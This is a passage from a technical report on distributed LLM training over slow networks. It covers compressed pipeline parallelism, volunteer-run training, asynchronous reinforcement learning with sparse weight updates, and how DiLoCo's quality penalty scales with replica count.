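Pluralis calls the compression lossless, which is true of the transfer. The model itself is more restricted than the one it replaces, because its layers can use only 40 of 4,096 directions to pass on their results. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that this restriction does little harm, because the matrices whose outputs are added to the running sum drift toward a few directions during ordinary training anyway.

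### Does the restricted model learn as well?

In Pluralis's own tests, restricted models did slightly better than unrestricted ones. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a restricted two-billion-parameter model for 12 hours over simulated 80 Mb/s links. It reached a perplexity of 23.01 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 23.08 for an unrestricted model with 100 Gb/s links (lower is better). They also trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, and the restricted version reached 12.53, compared with 12.61 for the unrestricted one.

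The largest test used real connections to train a model with eight billion parameters on 64 GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. Each stage held one layer, and neighboring stages were always in different regions, connected at 60 to 350 Mb/s. With compression, training ran as fast as in a single region with at least 16 Gb/s, while without compression it was 13 times slower. The GPUs were NVIDIA's small L4 cards, which leave more time for each transfer than faster chips would.

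Other researchers got worse results with the method. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined it with SparseLoCo in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) combined it with Muon in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*. Both teams compared models trained on the same number of tokens.

| Test | Parameters | Compression | Loss without it | Loss with it |
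|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeidi and colleagues | 512 million | 8× | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Obeidi and colleagues | 512 million | 96× | 2.73 | 2.96 |
| Obeidi and colleagues | 1 billion | 8× | 2.75 | 2.91 |
| Janson and colleagues | 150 million | 4× | 3.13 | 3.39 |
| Janson and colleagues | 500 million | 6× | 2.84 | 3.09 |
| Janson and colleagues | 1 billion | 8× | 2.68 | 3.05 |

At close to Pluralis's rate of compression, the loss rose from 2.73 to 2.96, a 26% increase in perplexity. That is much larger than any increase DiLoCo causes at similar model sizes.

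These tests aren't decisive. The two papers aren't independent, because Janson and Belilovsky worked on both, and Janson and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own. Pluralis also designed its method for a modified AdamW, with an exchange at every step. When Obeidi and colleagues used ordinary data parallelism with AdamW, eightfold compression raised the loss only from 2.75 to 2.81. Snewin mentions a successful outside replication with one billion parameters. Still, the claim of "no degradation" looks too strong.

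A measurement by Janson and colleagues suggests why. In an ordinary model with a width of 1,024, about 250 directions carry 99% of the activations' strength after the embeddings are subtracted. That redundancy would justify compressing by a factor of 4, but at a factor of 100 the model has to learn to do without most of the directions it would normally use.

Their alternative, MAPL, lets each boundary learn its own subspace during training instead of imposing one on the whole model. With eightfold compression, the one-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.68 without compression. A version that also quantized the activations reached 16-fold compression with a loss of 2.76. However, its average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 43.3 to 32.4, about what guessing would give, so a small rise in loss can hide serious damage.

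### Pipelines run by volunteers

Pluralis tested its method in public in September 2025 with Node-0, a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Snewin reports that 303 participants trained it for over three weeks, many of them on connections slower than 100 Mb/s. At 100 Mb/s, sending the activations for one 4,096-token text from one stage to the next would have taken about 5 seconds, and compression cut this to 0.05 seconds. Machines with the same stage also had to average their gradients, which they compressed by a factor of 64 with PowerSGD. The model trained on 36 billion tokens, or about five per parameter, while the usual rule for a well-trained model is 20 or more.

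The next run went much further, training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026 (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). In all, 330 outside machines took part, at most about 60 at a time, and more than half of them had gaming GPUs.

The model had seven stages. Outsiders could join only the middle five, each of which had four layers and at most 1.3 billion parameters. By the rule above, a stage of that size needs about 20 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card. Pluralis freed more space on the card by keeping the optimizer state in the computer's ordinary memory.

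The traffic for one text of 4,096 tokens works out as follows.

- Uncompressed: 4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits = 671 million bits, or 3.4 seconds at 200 Mb/s, the minimum speed for joining
- Compressed 100 times: 6.7 million bits, or 0.03 seconds

The median outside machine computed for 0.28 seconds per batch and waited 0.14 seconds for data. Bandwidth can't explain most of that wait, and Avraham and colleagues found that latency and the type of GPU limited the speed. Because the messages are so small, distance matters again, as it does for tensor parallelism.

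Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s (NVIDIA's data center GPU before Blackwell) with the same theoretical computing power. That is impressive for home and rented machines that kept joining and leaving. The evidence on quality is weaker. The loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a single cluster, but the reference run used the same compression and stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore measures the effect of unreliable machines, but not the effect of the compression.

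The run also depended heavily on Pluralis. The company operated the first and last stages, which accounted for 30% of the computing power, and four machines in each middle stage. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds the full weights. That was true of the volunteers, but Pluralis's services saved checkpoints of the model.

Pluralis has since trained a larger model. Its *What is Agora?* lists a September 2026 run that trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, and describes the run as a systems test. The machines in this run sent activations directly to each other between stages, instead of through coordinating machines as in the earlier runs.

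Macrocosmos's Orion-100B is probably the largest model that anyone has split over the internet. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters in 16 stages, with three GPUs for each stage. The 48 GPUs were in five US data centers and had a median upload speed of 856 Mb/s. By the memory rule, each stage needs 100 GB, but each GPU had 80 GB, so the run must have stored some numbers in fewer bits or outside the GPU. The run used ResBM, which trains small compressing layers at each stage boundary as part of the model, and cut the size of the activations sent between stages by a factor of 64.

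Cruz reports about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place. That figure covers only the training phases, which took 82% of the time, so the overall speed was closer to 53%. The run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or one token for every 90 parameters. It shows that a pipeline of this size can run at a useful speed, but a model this early in training gives almost no evidence of final quality.

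### Mixing full replicas with pipelines

A single run can use both large servers and small machines. Obeidi and colleagues let each participant with a server train a full, uncompressed replica, while each group of weaker participants shares one through a compressed pipeline. All the replicas synchronize with SparseLoCo every 50 steps.

Averaging the two kinds of replica moves the trainable embeddings out of the subspace, so after each synchronization Obeidi and colleagues transfer the part outside the subspace to the fixed table, which every stage already stores. They also dropped Pluralis's rule that keeps the weight matrices inside the subspace, so their compression discards some information. Restoring the rule raised the model's loss from 2.84 to 2.88.

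The experiments used eight replicas to train models with 178 million and 512 million parameters, and also tested compression without the mixing at one billion parameters. The 512-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.73 without compression.

| Compression | All replicas compressed | Half of them compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 8× | 2.84 | 2.82 |
| 96× | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 768× | 3.07 | 3.00 |

Uncompressed replicas pull the average back toward directions that the compressed ones can't use, which helps most when compression is strong. But when replicas exchanged data at every step, mixing the two kinds was slightly worse than compressing every replica, at 2.83 against 2.81.

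Training longer recovers much of the lost quality. With 20% more tokens, the eightfold-compressed model reached 2.78, and the mixed version 2.75, almost level with the original. For someone with idle GPUs and a slow connection, the extra 20% of computing may be worthwhile.

The speed estimates need more caution. Obeidi and colleagues simulated a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages and report more than 97% utilization at 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s with eightfold compression. With the same compression, a middle stage in the running example would spend 234 seconds uploading for every 40 seconds computing. Utilization above 97% is possible only if the GPUs are far slower than the servers in that example, as they may be for the people this method is meant for.

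### Giving each participant some of the experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to save memory, because their experts are separate blocks. In SPES, a method from Zhang and colleagues, every node stores the whole model but trains only its own experts and the parts that all tokens use. It keeps gradients and running averages only for what it trains, so the other experts need only one stored number per parameter instead of four. At each synchronization, the nodes average the common parts and copy each expert from the node that trained it.

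For a two-billion-parameter model with 16 experts on 16 GPUs, this reduced memory from 55 GB to 35 GB per GPU, enough to fit on a 48 GB card, and cut communication by a third. Each node still has to store and download every expert, so no matter how many nodes join, memory can fall by at most a factor of 4 and communication by at most half.

SPES also wastes some training data, because a token sent to an expert assigned to another node doesn't update that expert. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues blend similar experts every 500 steps early in the run. This raised the average benchmark score from 50.5 to 51.3.

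In the fairest comparison, with models of about one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, SPES averaged 51.0 on eight benchmarks, DiLoCo 50.5 and centralized training 49.7. Zhang and colleagues also trained models with two and seven billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, and built a nine-billion-parameter model by starting from an existing one. All three scored about as well as published models of similar size, though the published models were trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues describe the two-billion-parameter run as training "over internet connections", but its nodes had 17 Gb/s Ethernet, about 150 times the upload speed in the running example.

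### The 107-billion-parameter test

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model with 107 billion parameters over a 1 Gb/s network, 357 times faster than ordinary data parallelism. The method is a form of DiLoCo. Every cluster has to hold a full replica of the model, because each pipeline stays inside one cluster and only pseudo-gradients cross the slow link. DiLoCoX compresses the pseudo-gradients with low-rank matrices and quantization, and sends them while the next round of training runs.

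The factor of 357 mostly reflects a very slow baseline. Qi and colleagues estimate that one uncompressed exchange of a 100-billion-parameter model among three clusters takes 1.18 hours at 1 Gb/s. Nobody would train a model with such an exchange at every step, and almost any method that synchronizes rarely would beat that baseline by a large factor.

The DiLoCoX paper also claims "negligible degradation" in quality, but the evidence is thin. The 1 Gb/s links were simulated, the dataset was small and the run lasted only 4,000 steps. DiLoCoX applies each update a full round late. When Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tried this on a much smaller model, it raised perplexity by 12.5%. A longer run on more data would be needed to tell whether the delay does less harm to a model with 107 billion parameters.

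## Reinforcement learning with scattered machines

The methods described so far are for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This stage suits slow networks much better, because most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and the machines that generate them never exchange gradients.

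Generators run the model to produce attempts at tasks, and a smaller group of trainers updates its parameters. The generators send text and scores to the trainers, which send back new parameters. The text needs little bandwidth. A batch of 4,096 attempts averaging 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, is about 160 megabytes across all generators. If a generator goes offline, the run loses only that generator's unfinished attempts.

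Generators also need less memory. Running a model at 16-bit precision takes 2 bytes per parameter, plus some space for the text in progress. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore takes up 144 GB on a generator, an eighth of the memory needed to train it.

### One round of training

Most of the runs described here use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it.

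1. The generators write several attempts at the same problem, often 16.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainers subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
4. They change the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the attempts with positive advantages and less likely to write the others.

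If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Many systems discard such groups and generate more, which shifts even more of the work to the generators.

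Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time, and Epoch AI notes that memory speed, rather than arithmetic, limits how fast it writes. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), one batch of 32,000-token attempts from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours.

### Generating with old parameters

In the simplest version of RL, the trainers wait for the generators' attempts, and then the generators wait for the new parameters. Asynchronous RL keeps both groups busy by letting the generators use an older version of the model. Suppose sending out a new version of the model takes about as long as one round of training.

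1. The trainers are turning version 2 into version 3, using attempts that have already arrived.
2. Meanwhile, version 2 is on its way to the generators.
3. The generators are still writing with version 1.
4. When version 3 is ready, the trainers use the attempts from version 1 to make version 4.

The attempts are then two versions old. On a fast network, the generators would already have had version 2, so the attempts would be only one version old.

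This kind of staleness does less harm than applying old gradients, as Delayed DiLoCo does. The trainers compute a new gradient with the current parameters, and only the text is old. A correct solution is still correct, whichever version of the model wrote it. But the old text is no longer a fair sample of what the current model would write. Trainers can correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. A token whose probability has risen from 20% to 30% gets a weight of 1.5. Very large ratios can wreck the model, so trainers cap them or ignore those tokens.

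The safe amount of lag depends on the algorithm. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its scores rose as fast as without any lag. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) tested two algorithms at a lag of eight steps, and the model's scores collapsed with one of them.

The lags that different groups report aren't directly comparable, because a "step" may contain several updates to the model. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per round, so its lag of two rounds was at least 16 updates.

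A single long attempt can also delay a whole batch. Senghaas and colleagues therefore gave the generators new parameters during an attempt, so several versions of the model could write parts of the same text. They discarded any attempt that involved more than eight versions. Without these updates, each training step took more than twice as long.

### INTELLECT-2

In spring 2025, the company Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-2, which took QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it for about two weeks on a collection of 285,000 math and programming problems. The trainers were in one trusted cluster, but anyone could contribute a generator. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announcement, four RTX 3090 gaming GPUs were enough.

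Epoch AI puts the number of contributing nodes at more than 800. Only 18 contributors are thanked by name in the paper, so probably many of these machines had the same owners. Generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much computing as training.

Relay servers sent each new 62 GB version to the generators in 14 minutes on average, or at about 590 Mb/s. In the main experiment, the trainers had enough checked attempts for a batch about 29 minutes after that. The cycle therefore took 43 minutes, while a round of training took 21. A lag of two rounds covers 42 of those 43 minutes, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that the trainers were hardly ever idle.

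The model itself improved only slightly.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The largest gain, 2.2 points, is worth less than one question on a 30-question exam. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of RL, which left less to gain. The run was also meant to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but it was too short for that. Although INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the system works, it is weak evidence about how much a model can learn this way.

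### Checking the generated text

A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model, stopping early or choosing easy problems. Prime Intellect used trusted machines, called validators, to check for each of these.

The main check, TOPLOC, makes the generator record a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished text through the real model and compares fingerprints. Because the validator already has the whole text, it can process all the tokens at once, up to 100 times faster than the generator wrote them. The comparison allows for small rounding differences between GPUs but detects a different model or a more heavily quantized one. Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.

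A cheater could still generate the text with a small model and then run the large model over it once to get valid fingerprints. To catch this, the validators checked the probabilities that the large model gave to the tokens in the text. Text from a small model contains too many tokens that have a very low probability under the large one.

To keep generators from ending attempts early, validators accepted an attempt only if it reached the maximum length or ended with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%. Generators couldn't choose their own problems. A formula assigned them based on the machine's address, the step and the number of submissions the machine had already made, and validators could repeat the calculation. Validators tested a random selection of submissions, usually within a minute, and expelled machines that failed.

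The scores seem to have been less protected than the text. The generators themselves ran the tests on the programs the model wrote, and the paper describes only one check on the reported scores, that they fell within the allowed range. Text is still much easier to check than a pseudo-gradient, which has no comparable shortcut for checking it.

### Sending only the changes

The parameters account for most of the traffic in RL, and nearly all of it is redundant. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After each update, about 99% of the parameters were unchanged at the precision that generators use.

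RL updates are often too small to change the rounded parameters that generators use. Trainers store parameters in 32 bits, but generators usually use a 16-bit format called BF16, which has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, these values are about 0.00012 apart. RL uses small learning rates, and a typical update changes a parameter by about 0.000003, one-fortieth of that gap. Even if every update pushes in the same direction, the rounded value changes only about once in 40 updates. Larger parameters have wider gaps, so their rounded values change even less often.

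The trainers can therefore send only the values that changed, and the generators get exactly the same model as if they had downloaded all of it. Unlike the sparsification used in pre-training, this loses no information. The trainers keep the smaller changes in their 32-bit copy until they add up to enough to alter a rounded value. Pre-training uses learning rates about a hundred times higher, so many more of its updates change the rounded values.

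Each message also has to include the positions of the values that changed. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) stores the distance from one changed position to the next instead of the full position. If 1% of the values change, the average distance is 100, and most distances fit in one byte. The arithmetic below is for a model with 72 billion parameters and the connections in the running example.

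- Full copy: 72 billion × 16 bits = 1.15 trillion bits, or 144 GB
- Transfer time: 2.9 hours to upload at 110 Mb/s, 38 minutes to download at 500 Mb/s
- Changes only: 720 million × (16 bits for the value + about 10 for the distance) ≈ 18.7 billion bits, or 2.3 GB
- Transfer time: 170 seconds to upload, 37 seconds to download

The trainers upload each version only once, to cloud storage or a relay, and every generator downloads it from there.

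Other groups have measured similar or larger savings. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* used an 8-bit format, which hides even more of the changes. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives figures for a model file of about a terabyte. Baseten, which also runs models for customers, tested the large model GLM-5.3.

| Source | Full copy | Changes only | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
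| Miahi and Belilovsky | 14 GB | 108 MB | 130× |
| Ruan and colleagues | 16 GB | 202 MB | 79× |
| Miahi | 9 GB | 82 MB | 110× |
| Fireworks AI | 1,100 GB | 22 GB | 50× |
| Baseten | 769 GB | 1.7 GB | 460× |

Baseten's figure comes from a single test case in which only 0.09% of the values differed, so it may not be typical. Systems also have to publish a full copy now and then, because a machine that joins late has nothing to apply the changes to. Fireworks AI's saving is 94% with these copies included, or a factor of about 17. Miahi published a full copy with every twentieth version, and a new machine could download it, apply the later changes and start work in about two minutes.

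Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that, for a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds of computing between updates, generators need 20 Gb/s to stay busy 90% of the time if they download full copies, and 0.2 Gb/s if they download only the changes. The technique spread quickly, and by July 2026 the open-source RL library verl included it, according to its *Delta Weight Sync* page.

### INTELLECT-3 and the runs of 2026

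Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, is larger and much better known. Senghaas and colleagues trained the 106-billion-parameter model on 512 H200 GPUs in a single cluster with 400 Gb/s links. For RL, they used 16 servers as trainers and 44 as generators. The run shows that asynchronous RL works at this size, but it didn't test slow connections or strangers' machines.

INTELLECT-3's training might have worked over slower links. Sending a full copy of the model at INTELLECT-2's transfer speed would take about 48 minutes, or roughly two of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute training steps, and the run already tolerated longer lags. Sending only the changed values should be far quicker, but INTELLECT-3 used the Muon optimizer. Miahi and Belilovsky's explanation of why so few values change applies to Adam-style optimizers, and they caution that others may behave differently.

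The largest run with generators in several regions trained Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, using GPUs in three regions. After every training step, the trainers uploaded the changes to the model, "a handful of gigabytes", to cloud storage. Generator clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them, with no direct connection to the trainers. Training continued through several generator outages.

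Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so tiny numerical differences between the generators and the trainers could send the same token to different experts. The generators had to report which experts they had used for each token so that the trainers could use the same ones.

On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. Some of that gain came from additional pre-training, and Cursor published no comparison with a run on machines in one place. But Cursor chose this setup for a commercial product at close to the largest scale in use, which is stronger evidence for it than any of the small experiments.

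Ruan and colleagues trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using generators in up to four regions. At 1 Gb/s, sending a full copy of the 8-billion-parameter model would take 128 seconds, while generating a batch took only about 45. Sending just the changes took under 5 seconds, or 2.9 with several connections at once. The system gave faster machines more problems so that all of them finished at about the same time. It came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data center, which they calculated by taking the timings of their own runs and replacing the transfer times with those of a fast network.

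Miahi's run of July 2026 used much more modest hardware to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of paper abstracts. Fourteen Macs in four countries, including Miahi's own laptop, generated attempts at the questions and were linked by ordinary internet connections to a single B200, which trained the model. The model's single-attempt accuracy on new questions rose from 29% to 63%. On most steps, the B200 spent less than two seconds waiting for data, compared with about 140 seconds computing.

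The Macs ran an 8-bit version of the model on different software from the trainer's, so the two computed different token probabilities even when their versions matched. The ratio between the two probabilities was outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 for 6.5% of tokens, about twice the share in a standard setup on one GPU. But when a token is rare, even a tiny difference in probability makes a large ratio. For a third of the tokens outside the range, the two probabilities were less than 2 percentage points apart, and only 0.08% of all tokens differed by more than 20 points. Miahi therefore dropped tokens based on the difference instead of the ratio, and training stayed stable. Without a matching run in a data center, it isn't clear whether the slow links and mixed hardware reduced accuracy.

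In all these runs, each generator or group of generators had to hold the whole model, and the trainers needed fast links to one another. Miahi and Belilovsky tried to remove the need for fast links by combining RL with DiLoCo. Four trainers worked separately and sent only the changes large enough to alter a 16-bit value, and error feedback carried the rest over to later messages. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each message from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, and the final scores matched those of ordinary DiLoCo. But the trainers had to synchronize every eight steps, or every four for one of the models, instead of every few hundred. The generators received new parameters only when the trainers synchronized, so with a longer interval they would have been using parameters that were too old.

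## Estimating how much model quality is lost

Most comparisons between slow-network methods and data parallelism give a difference in loss, such as 2.950 against 2.881. It is hard to judge from that difference whether the slow network is worth using. An easier measure to use is the compute penalty, the factor by which training compute must grow for a slow-network run to match the quality of an ordinary data center run. A penalty of 1.25 means 25% more compute.

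### A fair comparison

Both runs have to train a model of the same size on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is equal. DiLoCo's replicas therefore split the batch. If data parallelism uses a million tokens per step, each of eight DiLoCo replicas uses 125,000.

Each method also needs its learning rate and batch size tuned separately. The most thorough comparison is a scaling-law study from Google, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. For every model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, the researchers tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes with both methods, plus five outer learning rates for DiLoCo. They extended a grid if the best result fell at its edge. They used the usual 20 tokens per parameter and a synchronization interval of 30 steps.

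### From a loss gap to a compute penalty

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of the model. For data parallelism, the Google researchers got

loss = 18.129 × N^(−0.0953),

where N is the number of parameters. At 6 operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the compute is 120 × N². Cutting the loss by a factor of r therefore takes r^(2 ÷ 0.0953), or about r²¹, times as much compute. For eight replicas and 2.4 billion parameters:

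- Loss ratio: 2.351 ÷ 2.326 ≈ 1.0107
- Compute penalty: 1.0107²¹ ≈ 1.25

Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so closing even a small gap in loss takes much more compute. By this formula, making up for a loss that is 1% too high takes 23% more compute, and making up for one that is 4% too high takes 2.3 times the original amount.

The formula wrongly lets the loss fall to zero. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the real curve flattens out at some floor. When Thérien and colleagues added a floor to their own scaling laws, the error in predicting the loss of their 3.1-billion-parameter models fell by about four-fifths. Their best fit put the floor at 1.71, which makes the penalty for a 1% gap a factor of about 1.3 at a loss of 2.14 and about 1.6 at a loss of 1.90. They suspect that 1.71 is too high, so these factors are probably too high as well. Still, the penalty for the same percentage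 gap grows as models get better, so the penalties below, which all use the formula without a floor, may be too low for large models.

### The DiLoCo scaling laws

The percentages show how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of data parallelism in the Google study. The last column applies the conversion above.

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute penalty, 8 replicas |
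|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.2% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | no test | – |
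| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | no test | – |

With eight replicas, the gap between DiLoCo and data parallelism shrinks with each increase in model size up to 2.4 billion parameters. With two replicas, DiLoCo overtakes data parallelism at that size and stays ahead in larger models.

The results for the two largest models are less certain. Tuning these models would have cost too much, so the researchers predicted good settings from the smaller ones. They had two methods of predicting settings for DiLoCo but only one for data parallelism. For the 10-billion-parameter model with one replica, switching between the two DiLoCo methods changed the loss from 2.086 to 2.103, a difference four times as large as DiLoCo's lead over data parallelism. I read the result for two replicas as a tie. With four replicas, the gap stopped shrinking after 2.4 billion parameters, though imperfect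 settings could also explain that.

Thérien and colleagues reproduced part of the trend. With 16 replicas, the gap narrowed steadily as models grew, but with fewer replicas it didn't always narrow, and they aren't sure why. At 3.1 billion parameters, DiLoCo with 16 replicas had a gap of 3.3%, which amounts to a penalty of about 2.

Even a single replica beat data parallelism at every size, as it did in the tests by Horoi and colleagues. At 2.4 billion parameters, the extra outer step saved about 8% of the computing. A data center can use this step too, which makes it harder to match. At that size, eight replicas need 1.36 times as much computing as one replica, compared with 1.25 times as much as data parallelism.

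Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the Google researchers also tried 4 and 16 times that many, with up to four replicas. The differences between methods hardly changed, even though they didn't retune the settings.

Studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate long synchronization intervals better. In the Google study, larger models lost less quality from long intervals, up to 300 steps. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite with an interval of 1,000 steps, which barely hurt a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. They trained the smallest model on a different dataset, so size may not explain the difference. Still, anyone planning a large run shouldn't assume that the model's size will make a very long interval safe.

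### Decoupled DiLoCo against its baseline

With eight replicas, the largest model in the Google study had 2.4 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* covers models of up to nine billion parameters with eight learners, and reports that the method matched data parallelism at every size. The average benchmark scores below come from the runs without hardware failures, and each pair lists data parallelism first.

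| Model | Training tokens | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 260 billion | 61.8 / 62.1 | 47.8 / 47.4 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

Benchmark scores give only a rough estimate of the loss. Training the two-billion-parameter model on ten times as many tokens raised its text score by 6.7 points, so 25% more computing should raise it by well under one point. Noise can easily hide a difference that small. On one of the text benchmarks, the score went from 61.2 with four learners to 55.8 with eight and back up to 59.5 with 16. The results rule out a penalty of 3 or 4, but they are too noisy to distinguish a penalty of 1.25 from none.

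With 16 learners, the smallest model's image score was 33.6, compared with 38.2 for data parallelism. The Google team expects the gap to shrink with larger models and longer runs, but it didn't publish a run with more than 16 learners.

Two groups disagree about how well models trained with DiLoCo perform after fine-tuning. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a small chatbot with about 550 million parameters on eight replicas. The loss curve looked smooth, but after fine-tuning the model scored 25% on MMLU, a four-choice exam, which is no better than guessing. The version trained with data parallelism scored 33%. Switching to data parallelism after pre-training didn't help. Their paper, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, concludes that DiLoCo does lasting damage to the model's internal representations.

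I think a badly tuned run is the more likely explanation. Their DiLoCo loss was 0.15 to 0.20 above the baseline, while the gap in the Google study was 0.045 with the same number of replicas and a model of about the same size. They took their settings from earlier studies and synchronized every 100 steps instead of every 30. The Decoupled DiLoCo team fine-tuned its five-billion-parameter models and found no general collapse. The model trained with DiLoCo scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4), much higher on math (35.4 against 23.8) and about the same on two other tests.

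### Would 10,000 replicas cost six times the compute?

Epoch AI estimates from the Google study that going from one node to eight carries a 1.5-fold compute penalty, and that "naively" the penalty for 10,000 nodes would be 6-fold. The second number follows from the first if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the penalty by 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, the penalty is 1.5^4.43, or about 6.0.

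The estimate depends heavily on the starting factor. A factor of 1.5 fits the 550-million-parameter model, compared with one replica. The factor for 2.4 billion parameters is 1.36, and the same rule then gives about 4 for 10,000 replicas. The Google researchers also fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo runs, in which loss grows as the number of replicas raised to the power of 0.0116. That formula gives a factor of 1.6 for eight replicas and almost 9 for 10,000.

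All three numbers are extrapolated more than a thousandfold from data on eight replicas. Horoi and colleagues have since tested DiLoCo with up to 128 replicas, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. Converting their losses tests the rule directly.

| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | Penalty, 178 million parameters | Penalty, 512 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
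| 32 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 25 | no test |

The rule works for eight replicas but fails badly by 64. Comparing losses directly, without the formula, gives a similar answer. The 512-million-parameter model trained using DiLoCo with 64 replicas reached a loss of 2.863. The 178-million-parameter model trained with data parallelism reached a slightly worse loss, 2.881, on about an eighth of the compute. So the DiLoCo run wasted roughly six-sevenths of its compute.

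The estimate could still hold if larger models or better averaging reduce the penalty enough. At 64 replicas, the penalty was a third lower for the larger of the two models, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. With IsoLoCo, an averaging method that evens out the strengths of the directions in the combined update, the penalty at 64 replicas was about 1.9 for the larger model, but it was still about 7 for the smaller model with 128 replicas.

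I don't think anyone can say yet whether the penalty for 10,000 replicas would be a factor of 3 or 300, so it is better to avoid having that many. The penalty depends on the number of replicas, and many computers can share one replica, through a pipeline or through data parallelism inside a cluster. With 500 computers per replica, a run on 10,000 computers has only 20 replicas.

### How batch size limits the number of replicas

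Every replica needs its own text at every step. Adding replicas therefore requires either a larger total batch or a smaller share of the batch for each replica, and both cause problems.

Larger batches help only up to the critical batch size, which Thérien and colleagues define as the largest batch whose final loss is within 1% of the best. Beyond it, a run with a fixed number of tokens takes fewer steps, but each step makes hardly any more progress. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) shows that for a 320-million-parameter model trained with Muon, the total text needed to reach a given loss rose at the largest batch sizes.

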